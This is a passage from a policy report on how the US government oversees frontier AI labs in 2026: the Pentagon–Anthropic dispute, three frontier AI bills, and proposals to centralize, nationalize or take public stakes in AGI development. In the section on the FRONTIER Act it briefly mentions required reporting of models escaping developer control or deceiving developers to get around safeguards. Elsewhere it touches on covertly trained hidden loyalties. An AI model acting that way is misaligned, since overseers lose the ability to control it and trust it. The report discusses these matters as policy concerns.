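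Ordinary buyers also specify how a product should behave, and a tax office has good reason to want a chatbot that answers accurately and doesn't lecture people. Neutrality is harder to specify than accuracy. Officials have to decide which answers count as ideological, and an order that singles out one side's ideas strongly suggests which ones. The order could also affect the public, because a lab that trains one main model for all its customers may find it cheaper to change that model than to build another for the government. Claude Gov shows that separate versions are possible, at least for a big customer. Disclosure makes the order fairly mild so far. It would become much stronger if officials also used the reasoning in Katsas's opinion to treat a model's trained values as a security risk when they disliked those values.

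### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Hegseth's side argues first from accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can remove Amodei. A missile maker does not pick the targets. If every supplier attached its own moral code, a commander would have to know dozens of codes before giving an order, and might learn in combat that one of them applied. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, defends the ruling, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

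Anthropic accepts much of this, since it agrees that the government makes military decisions. But it objects that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is old or missing. For example, federal agencies can already buy commercial data about Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could turn scattered records into a file on nearly everyone. Elected legislators have not decided whether to allow that, so in practice the executive branch would decide, often in secret, which weakens the case for democratic control here.

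Even at its strongest, the argument for accountability justifies only a refusal to buy. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could just decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. According to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, the Pentagon invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

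Anthropic's supporters go too far, though, if they treat every exclusion as coercion, because nobody has a right to a defense contract. If the Pentagon does not want Claude in its systems, it can reasonably bar contractors from installing it there. Exclusion becomes coercion when the government restricts business unrelated to the military's own systems, as Hegseth did when he told contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld mostly avoids doing this. Its label is harder to defend, because it brands an American company a security threat over a disagreement about terms, which frightens customers in a way that a canceled contract would not.

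### Direction without ownership

The Pentagon never got Anthropic to drop its two limits, but it got the freedom it wanted from Anthropic's competitors, which is how a large customer usually gets its way. This works while several labs offer models of similar quality and at least one will agree. It would work less well if a single lab were far ahead. The administration had promised never to do business with Anthropic again, but it needed the company's best model, Mythos. In April, with the designation still in force, White House officials were discussing collaboration on Mythos with Amodei, and the NSA was reportedly using the model.

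The government has gained considerable influence over how the military may use models and, through purchasing rules, a little over how models behave. No public evidence shows that officials have forced a lab to retrain a general model. Under the September ruling, a company that refuses the Pentagon's demand could lose all its defense customers. That would hurt a smaller company that sold mainly to the military more than it would hurt Anthropic.

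## Who would oversee the labs if Congress acts?

The recall of Anthropic's models and the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company both relied on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three substantial bills specifically for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

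### Three bills

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began working on her bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her to join him. They released a discussion draft in June and introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Trahan has since revised the bill again, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though she says they are still talking.

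Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Maloy, of Utah, is the only Republican formally backing any of the three bills. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to his press release on Targeted News Service.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
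|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Commerce Department regulator | New Commerce Department regulator; CAISI could set limits on development | New Commerce Department regulator |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Approval before release? | No general requirement | No license, but models must meet government standards | Yes |
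| Emergency powers | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce Secretary can order a halt | Government can block dangerous models |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Start date | July version: main rules due within 180 days | Emergency powers almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Not reported |

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. But it would go further by requiring every developer of an advanced model to get approval, whereas officials now stop only an occasional release. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards.

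The SAFE AI Act would have officials test models both before a company uses them internally and before it sells them. A lab may use a new model for its own research well before releasing it, and a review that begins shortly before release would miss that period. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If a model broke into a hospital's computers during a test, for example, the hospital could presumably seek damages from the lab. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations.

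The sponsors disagree most clearly about who should do the testing. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, but few such monitors exist. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the government must do the testing until a private market develops, and could then gradually hand the work over to assessors it has approved. Government testing seems right for the first few years, since officials would have only about five frontier labs to examine and wouldn't need an industry of auditors.

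### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE draft is the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development and the possibility that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. It would let CAISI require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what it puts into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

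Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce. Suppose a rule allowed a company to at most double the computation it uses for training each year. Inspectors could check compliance before the model was finished by counting the chips and the hours they ran. But if the company also found a training method twice as efficient, it would get the equivalent of four times as much computation while obeying the rule.

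A limit on capabilities would catch that improvement, but it is harder to apply because a company cannot know in advance exactly how capable a model will be. A company that exceeded the limit would presumably have to stop training or lock the model away. Human oversight is even harder to measure. An employee who approves a thousand AI-designed experiments a day is overseeing them in some sense, but few people would call that meaningful oversight.

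None of the government's interventions in 2026 restricted how quickly a lab could develop its next model. If CAISI used this power, officials would control the pace of development as well as the release, which would be a limited form of state direction. Opponents can fairly object that the limits would not bind Chinese developers and that the American lead is already short. Supporters can answer that a lead is worth little if the leading company loses control of its systems. The draft allows CAISI to impose limits but does not require it to, which leaves officials to settle this argument later.

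Oversight under the SAFE AI Act might begin too late. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would take effect around July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

### Commerce or the intelligence agencies?

By choosing Commerce, all three bills move away from Executive Order 14409, which relies on the NSA and classified tests.

The case for a civilian regulator is mainly procedural. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would have made rules by "notice and comment", according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In that process, an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments from anyone, and explains its final decision, which companies can then challenge in court. A small developer that was never invited to the White House could read what the government expected of it.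 ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* complains that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. "Regularly" overstates the public record, but the criteria are secret.

A civilian regulator could also cover more dangers than the NSA, whose threshold concerns only hacking. The July bill would have required companies to report stolen model weights, loss of control over a model, and cases in which a model deceived its developer to get around safeguards.

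One argument for having the intelligence agencies oversee the labs is their expertise. The NSA knows how foreign governments break into computers, and can judge whether a model would help them. It already has secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and it can keep its tests secret from developers and attackers. A new regulator would have to hire people before it could test anything. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July bill for creating the under secretary in a single line of its definitions section, while giving that official 180 days to set up most of the new system.

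But the NSA has an interest in the outcome. It was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, so it would be judging whether the public should have tools that the agency wants for its own operations. It could sincerely conclude that a model was too dangerous to sell when the main risk of selling it was that the NSA would lose its advantage.

Moving oversight to Commerce would not by itself make that oversight open or fair. Commerce sent the June letter that took Anthropic's models offline, under an export law that largely shields its decisions from court review. So the procedures Congress writes into a bill matter more than which department it picks. A reasonable compromise would let the NSA run classified hacking tests for a civilian regulator, which would publish everything else about the process. Judges would still have trouble reviewing a secret test score, but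 they can examine classified evidence in private.

Some members of Congress want a different overseer. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

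### What the labs ask for

OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for a federal framework would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore have little effect. OpenAI has a fair reason to want a deadline, since its wait to sell GPT-5.6 broadly had no fixed end. But even if CAISI finished on time and found a serious danger, it could not stop the launch. The main deterrent would be lawsuits after harm occurred, because the blueprint offers companies no blanket protection from liability for severe harms.

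Hashim and colleagues report that in early December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model, but only on narrow grounds. Politico obtained the draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a risk after completing an assessment. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained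 "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June.

The numbers come from California's frontier AI law, which uses them to define the catastrophes that companies must plan for. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to limit when the government may act. Officials probably could not have met this test when they recalled Fable 5 in June, at least on the evidence that became public.

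Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The second claim depends partly on whether the bill would displace the export-control powers that Commerce used in June. The word "imminent" is a problem either way, because officials who wait until an attack is imminent cannot take back model weights that a company has already published. But Anthropic has reason to fear a vaguer standard, since a federal judge found that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that after criticism from safety advocates, the company said it would revise the draft.

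### Would regulation protect the biggest labs?

Critics often object that large companies ask for regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals more. An outside audit and a team of compliance lawyers cost Google little compared with its revenue, but could consume much of a startup's budget. Large labs also have the staff to negotiate over technical rules that few officials understand.

The bills' sponsors reply that the heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argued in a statement released with the July FRONTIER Act that linking coverage to heavy spending on AI research spares smaller companies from "unnecessary federal red tape". *Congress moves at tech pace* explains how the bill's tiers worked. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computation would have had to publish information and report incidents. These basic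 duties had no revenue minimum, which closed a gap in the June draft that would have let a lab with billions from investors but no sales train frontier models without any obligations. More duties applied as a company's revenue or development spending rose, so labs with modest revenue but enormous spending fell into the heavier tiers. The top tier contained roughly five companies.

This addresses the worry about small startups fairly well. It helps less with a challenger just reaching the frontier, which would take on all the duties just as it began competing with companies that already had compliance departments. But the current informal system probably favors large labs too, since the White House went over its unpublished framework with four of them.

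A more serious danger is that the large labs will get rules too weak to restrict them. Anthropic's draft would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but evaluators who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft would also override some state laws. A large lab could benefit more from a weak federal law that cancels stronger state ones than from any burden the law puts on its competitors. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and many other groups asked that the government, rather than companies, set the standards, and that states remain free to go further.

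### A new Congress, a veto and the state laws

None of the three bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The July FRONTIER Act was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

Democrats then take control of Congress and will lead its committees, so they will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes. They can also act without the president's signature. A committee could subpoena officials or demand to see the framework that the administration has kept secret since August, although the administration might refuse to hand over classified parts.

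Legislation is harder because Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes), which would require many Republican votes. Sponsors could instead attach AI provisions to a defense or spending bill that he wanted to sign. They could also bargain over state laws. A September draft from Senate negotiators would have let Washington block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

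A veto would leave the executive branch with the powers it used in 2026, including export controls. It would also leave state laws in place, because a president cannot repeal them by executive order. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The leading American labs do business in all three states, so these laws act to some extent as national rules.

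The three state laws are still mainly rules about disclosure, and the lawmakers who led the work on them do not seem to think they are enough. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they warned that coordinated efforts to slow frontier development were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe, and asked the labs to work together on such efforts.

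## Could the government run AGI development itself, and would that be safer?

A centralized government project would replace or absorb the frontier labs, while the three main bills before Congress would leave them in private hands. Even Sam Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The government could probably fund such a project if officials were frightened enough, but it would have a harder time keeping the people who know how to build frontier models.

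### What a national project would cost

Frontier AI is now expensive even by federal standards. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, about a tenth of annual federal spending. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) puts the federal research and development budget at $200 billion. The four companies' plans come to nearly four times that. Military spending is between $900 billion and $1 trillion, depending on what one counts.

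A national project would not have to spend as much as the companies, because their total includes Amazon's warehouses and many of the new data centers will serve customers rather than train models. But a project that needed a quarter of the money would still cost $185 billion a year, almost enough to double the research budget. The companies also expect to earn their investment back, whereas a secret project with no customers would have no revenue.

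The cost may keep rising. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-4. This would require a data center with the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia's H100 chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people uses, and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast assumes that companies will keep improving their models mainly by using more computation.

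Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that rising costs should reduce the number of AGI projects, but not necessarily to one. If selling AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second company can enter the market, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Forethought therefore disagrees with people who conclude that only a government will eventually be able to afford AGI.

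The government may also be able to centralize AI without paying for new data centers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a president could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much of the country's computing capacity that nobody outside the government's project could train a frontier model. She acknowledges that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this. Claiming that much capacity would also leave many businesses short of the computing they had paid for.

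### What the government would get by seizing a lab

If the government seized a lab, it would have a frontier model at once, but competitors would soon overtake that model. To build the next one, officials would need the lab's training code, its data, and engineers who can keep enormous numbers of chips working together. They would also need its tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and never fully write down. According to jhallard, the former lab employee who imagined such a seizure, researchers choose many of the settings for a training run by judgment and often cannot explain why an experiment worked.

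This knowledge is hard to buy. Meta hired away leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it had still not caught up with the top labs when jhallard wrote in early 2026. The government would offer much less. Most federal civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, although a contractor running a government project could pay more.

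A lab also improves because people use its products. Engineers learn what to fix from customers' questions and complaints, and investors are more willing to pay for more chips when those products sell. A government that took a lab off the market to keep its models secret would lose that feedback and investment.

The researchers might also quit. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and jhallard writes that many of the most important researchers are already rich enough not to need a job. In jhallard's scenario, three or four key people leave within a month, and the remaining staff have to reorganize, which slows down the whole company, including its work unrelated to the government.

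Jhallard's scenario is fictional, but events at OpenAI show how much power a lab's staff can have. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Those employees had an attractive offer from another company, but if Washington took over every frontier lab at once, staff could only work for the government, go abroad or leave the field. In a war, many would probably stay for patriotic reasons, as physicists did in the 1940s.

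Researchers' bargaining power may not last, because the labs are trying to automate their own research. jhallard argues that a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under government pressure, while a lab with 15 executives supervising automated research looks much more like an ordinary defense contractor. Officials know how to pressure executives. A takeover could therefore become easier as AGI gets closer, and jhallard thinks that in the long run the government will most likely just wait.

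### What the government already runs and owns

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are the closest thing to a government AGI lab. At most of them, the government owns the site and equipment and pays a university or company to run the lab and employ the scientists. OODA Loop describes a proposal to copy this arrangement for AI, with the government owning the infrastructure and private companies operating it. Staff would not have to become civil servants, so they would have one less reason to quit.

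The national laboratories have excellent supercomputers, but not on the scale of the frontier labs. In October 2025 Nvidia announced a machine for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of its Blackwell chips, the largest in the Energy Department's plans at the time. The same month Anthropic announced a deal to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Nvidia's chips are more powerful, so the gap in computing power is smaller than ten to one, but Anthropic also had other suppliers.

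Trump gave these laboratories a larger role in AI in November 2025, when he signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. The order directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and have AI agents help run experiments. The platform is meant for the department's own scientists as well as companies, so the journalist Spencer Ackerman is too harsh when he dismisses the mission, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, as "a goofy name for providing AI companies with public datasets". But he is right that the private labs are partners. About two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed agreements to take part by the end of 2025. Genesis is meant for problems such as fusion energy and new materials. It does not replace any company's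 frontier model, and the government would have to change its purpose completely to make it an AGI project.

The government has more experience owning shares in technology companies than running them. It got its 2025 stake in Intel mostly by taking shares in exchange for grants it had already promised the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable grants, so the government would have to buy shares in them, accept shares as a gift or collect shares as a tax.

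### Would a single project race less?

Forethought researchers compare one Western AGI project with several in what they call a rough research note. They think it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Merging the companies that are racing one another would remove their incentive to skimp on safety. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could slow the race without a merger. Competition also has some good effects, since companies look for flaws in their rivals' models and publish safety research to look responsible.

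Centralizing AGI development in one government project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Combining all the West's chips should speed up the project, and a longer lead would give the US more time to pause when its systems become dangerous. But China might respond with a centralized project of its own, or try to delay the American one directly, such as by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project. Even with a long lead, politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

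The timing of the pause matters because researchers at Forethought think safety work is most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. A project that used none of its six-month lead to pause would be no safer than one with no lead.

### Would it be harder to rob?

A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, and it could draw on the government's best protection. Forethought expects it to be more secure, all else being equal. But it would also be the world's most valuable target, so spies would probably attack it earlier and with more resources. If the project grew larger than all the private labs combined, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the labs did.

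These effects would vary by thief. Better security would keep out criminal gangs and weaker states, whose motives to steal would change little. But China has the skill to exploit small mistakes and would have a much stronger reason to try. Forethought therefore thinks centralizing is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from getting them.

The government could also give several companies the same protection, or require them to meet the same security standard. A company that expected to make a fortune from AGI would have good reason to pay for the security if it could not operate otherwise.

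### Who would control the people in charge?

Forethought mainly objects that a single project would have far more power than any one lab has now. It would control the only advanced Western models, and no competitor would force it to sell them. It would also be closer to the White House, because a president has time to deal closely with one project but not with five.

Competing labs also employ people who could discover wrongdoing. If a few officials secretly trained the national model to obey them rather than the law, experts at other labs with comparable technology could study its behavior and notice. Without those labs, nearly everyone able to find the hidden loyalty might work for the officials responsible.

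Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company with other customers, and nobody in a single national project would have that independence.

A private company with the kind of lead Cotra describes could be just as dangerous, and nobody would have elected its leaders. Forethought suggests preventing such a lead instead of nationalizing the leader. One rule could require the leading lab to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Another could require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its top model, a measure that includes improvements in training methods. The second rule would limit how far ahead the leader could get, but it would also give spies more places from which to steal powerful weights.

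### How to build a safer project

Hastings-Woodhouse does not say whether the government should centralize AGI development. She assumes that it has done so, and uses interviews with experts on AI safety and governance to propose seven features that would make the project safer:

1. Technical staff report dangerous capabilities quickly, and have protected ways to dissent.
2. The project defines risk levels at which work must stop. Both engineers and leaders can order an emergency pause.
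3. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can refuse permission to train a new model or give an existing one more access.
4. Internal auditors examine how managers handle risk, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division tracks foreign projects and plans for crises such as stolen weights, military threats or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
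6. Another team develops ways to check that countries are obeying a possible treaty to limit AI, including controls built into chips.
7. The board sets limits on how much research AI systems may do and how closely people must supervise it.

Her reporting system would have three triggers: a regular date (perhaps every quarter), a set increase in effective computation, and the appearance of a capability on a list. Companies' safety policies offer models for the second. When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI's policy called for new tests whenever effective computation doubled, Anthropic's whenever it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. A capability would trigger a report well before it was dangerous enough to justify stopping the project.

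Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, a system intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to emergencies. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An engineer who disagreed with a decision could ask a representative to argue the case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the complaint, not just record it.

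She also wants the project's leaders to stay willing to abandon the race if evidence shows they cannot build AGI safely. This is good advice, but it conflicts with the most likely reason for starting such a project. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The board is the most important of the seven features, and possibly the weakest. In 2025 Trump fired members of several commissions that Congress had meant to be independent, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out while their lawsuits continued. A president might do the same to a board that slowed the project. Forethought had not seen any plan for checks that would survive once a project became powerful enough to ignore them. The project's leaders could also choose to stop selling its models, whereas a company that competes for customers has to keep selling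 them to stay in business.

Forethought suggests limiting the project to training the basic model, testing it for safety, and sharing nearly up-to-date versions with many companies. Those companies could then adapt the model and compete to sell their versions. The public would have a choice of products, but all of them would still depend on a basic model shaped by one organization.

### An allied project

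Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, prefers a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together in heavily guarded facilities. It would begin with a small pilot project, grow if that went well, and gradually absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. He argues that it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or a few large companies.

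The allies have bargaining power because several of the crucial chip suppliers are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If these allies could stop deliveries when an American president abused the project, they would be a stronger check than a board whose members the president could fire.

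Adding partners would also slow decisions and give more people access to secrets. The allies would have to trust Washington too, which may be harder after the June 2026 export controls. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for such a project, though its author warns that the details are almost certainly wrong.

### The case depends on the danger

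A centralized project looks most attractive if alignment, which means getting an AI system to reliably do what its makers intend, is hard. In that case, every project that builds AGI quickly takes a risk. Suppose three projects each had a 10% chance of creating a system that nobody could control. If those chances were independent, the chance of at least one such system would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Real labs use similar methods and would tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 10%. A single project could also stop without giving a domestic rival the lead.

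Even then, centralizing helps only if the project's leaders are willing to stop. Binding limits on several labs, like those the draft SAFE AI Act would allow, could produce the same pause without a takeover. If alignment is too hard to solve in time, the best available policy is probably an international halt, and a project that government officials had staked their careers on might get in the way of one.

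If theft is the main danger, what matters is whether the government can protect several labs as well as one. Researchers at Forethought see no reason in principle why it couldn't, though they admit that they aren't security experts. In practice, engineers with security clearances are scarce, and so are data centers that can resist a hostile state, so the government might manage to protect one site years before it could protect five. That would be a good argument for a shared, guarded site where companies rent space to train their most capable models, which they could do without merging.

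If abuse of power is the main danger, a centralized project is the worst choice unless one company is already close to a monopoly. Several labs watching one another, an independent regulator, and rules that force the leading lab to sell access would all spread power more widely. Forethought's researchers lean this way partly because they put the chance that misaligned AI destroys humanity's future below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who put it at 50% could accept their reasoning about power and still prefer a centralized project.

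### Nationalizing the labs if they fail

Other people want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with AGI. Schneier and Sanders argue that the labs may never make a lasting profit. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, the best ones are similar, and Chinese companies give away models that are only a few months behind. They argue that if investors abandoned OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should take them over because so many people depend on their products.

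Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, while public utilities ran the data centers and charged regulated prices, as they do for water and electricity. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. The new agencies would train models only on properly licensed data and accept no advertising money. Schneier and Sanders also want these agencies to make AI useful instead of pursuing AGI, which they call a fanciful and antisocial goal, so their plan would end two of the leading American AGI projects rather than take them over.

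A failed company is easier to nationalize than a successful one, because the government owes little compensation for worthless shares. But Schneier and Sanders, who propose nationalizing AI companies after a crash, want to pay researchers like civil servants and let anyone who objects leave. Google would probably survive the crash because it has other sources of income, and it could hire the best of the researchers who left. The proposal also depends on a crash that had not happened by December 2026. In May, Anthropic's sales were running at nearly $47 billion a year and the company was about to have its first profitable quarter, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI was weaker, and expected to lose $14 billion in 2026.

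A public lab could also compete with private ones instead of replacing them, as Sitaraman and Pascal propose for security reasons. It would give the government its own expertise and a model to use if companies refused its terms. The lab would need a budget closer to Google's than to a university's to stay at the frontier.

### Ackerman's case for confiscation

AI executives tell Washington that AI will decide the contest with China, and Altman has compared it to the atomic bomb. Ackerman argues that if they are right, AI is too important to leave to a few unelected billionaires, and only the state has comparable power. When the companies ask for rescue, he says, the government should use the Defense Production Act to dictate prices just short of confiscation, or put the companies into receivership. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) adds that the owners should get nothing,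 after some readers mistook an earlier column for a call to bail them out.

The first part of this argument is hard for the industry to answer, because a company cannot easily claim both to hold the fate of the free world and to be an ordinary private business. The plan is weaker, since Ackerman concedes that the Act may not permit outright nationalization. He suggests that Congress restore the old power to requisition property and that Democrats threaten to add justices to the Supreme Court. Even then, the Constitution would require the government to pay for any property it took.

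He also relies on the military to take control of the data centers, although he has spent much of his career criticizing its abuses. He hopes that socialists in power would use the machinery for peaceful ends, but their opponents would inherit it as soon as the socialists lost an election.

### Sharing the gains

Equity stakes appeal to people who agree on little else. Trump said in June 2026 that a partnership between the public and the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", and Altman had spent months suggesting to officials that the government take a stake. Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it creates should benefit everyone.

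Their proposals differ greatly in size and purpose. OpenAI's 5% would mostly share profits, perhaps by adding shares to the government's investment accounts for children. OpenAI wants other labs to contribute too, but Tom's Hardware found no sign in July that any would. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take 50% of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The public's shares would carry votes and board seats, under an independent commission. Sanders wants control as well as money because, he says in his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Americans must be able to slow AI down.

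Neither plan would make people rich soon. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, enough for a single payment of about $150 to each American. The senator's office expects his fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay everyone $1,000 a year, which would take about $340 billion annually, or nearly 5% of the fund. The big technology companies pay annual dividends of less than 1% of their share price, and OpenAI loses money, so the commission would have to sell shares every year or make the companies pay out much more.

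A stake would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it is supposed to check. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government with OpenAI shares would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit a release. Blocking a dangerous OpenAI model would reduce the value of the public's investment, while blocking a competitor's model might increase it. Equal stakes in every lab would remove the reason for favoritism but not the reason for leniency. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs are offering shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Foreign customers could also lose trust. Quartz warns that allies might question whether American AI companies are independent of their government, as the US government did with the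 Chinese company Huawei.

Ordinary taxes on profits would share the gains without most of these problems, although they would raise little from a company that reinvests everything it earns.

### Thierer's case against state control

Adam Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street, rejects any government ownership of AI companies, from small equity stakes to full ownership. He argues that nobody can know which technical ideas will work, so society learns by letting many companies try and most of them fail. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies and methods to support, and companies would put their effort into pleasing officials. Cato Institute (2026) adds that AI may be where the internet was in 1996, and asks what would have happened if Washington had invested in Yahoo or MySpace.

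Thierer's best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn had observed that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to protect the companies they rely on. President Jimmy Carter put Kahn in charge of the board, where he concluded that it could not be fixed and helped Congress abolish it.

Recent evidence also supports his warning about political pressure. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official with a similar share in an AI lab could object to a model's answers just as easily. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* similarly warns that a government-run model might give more weight to different newspapers depending on who was president.

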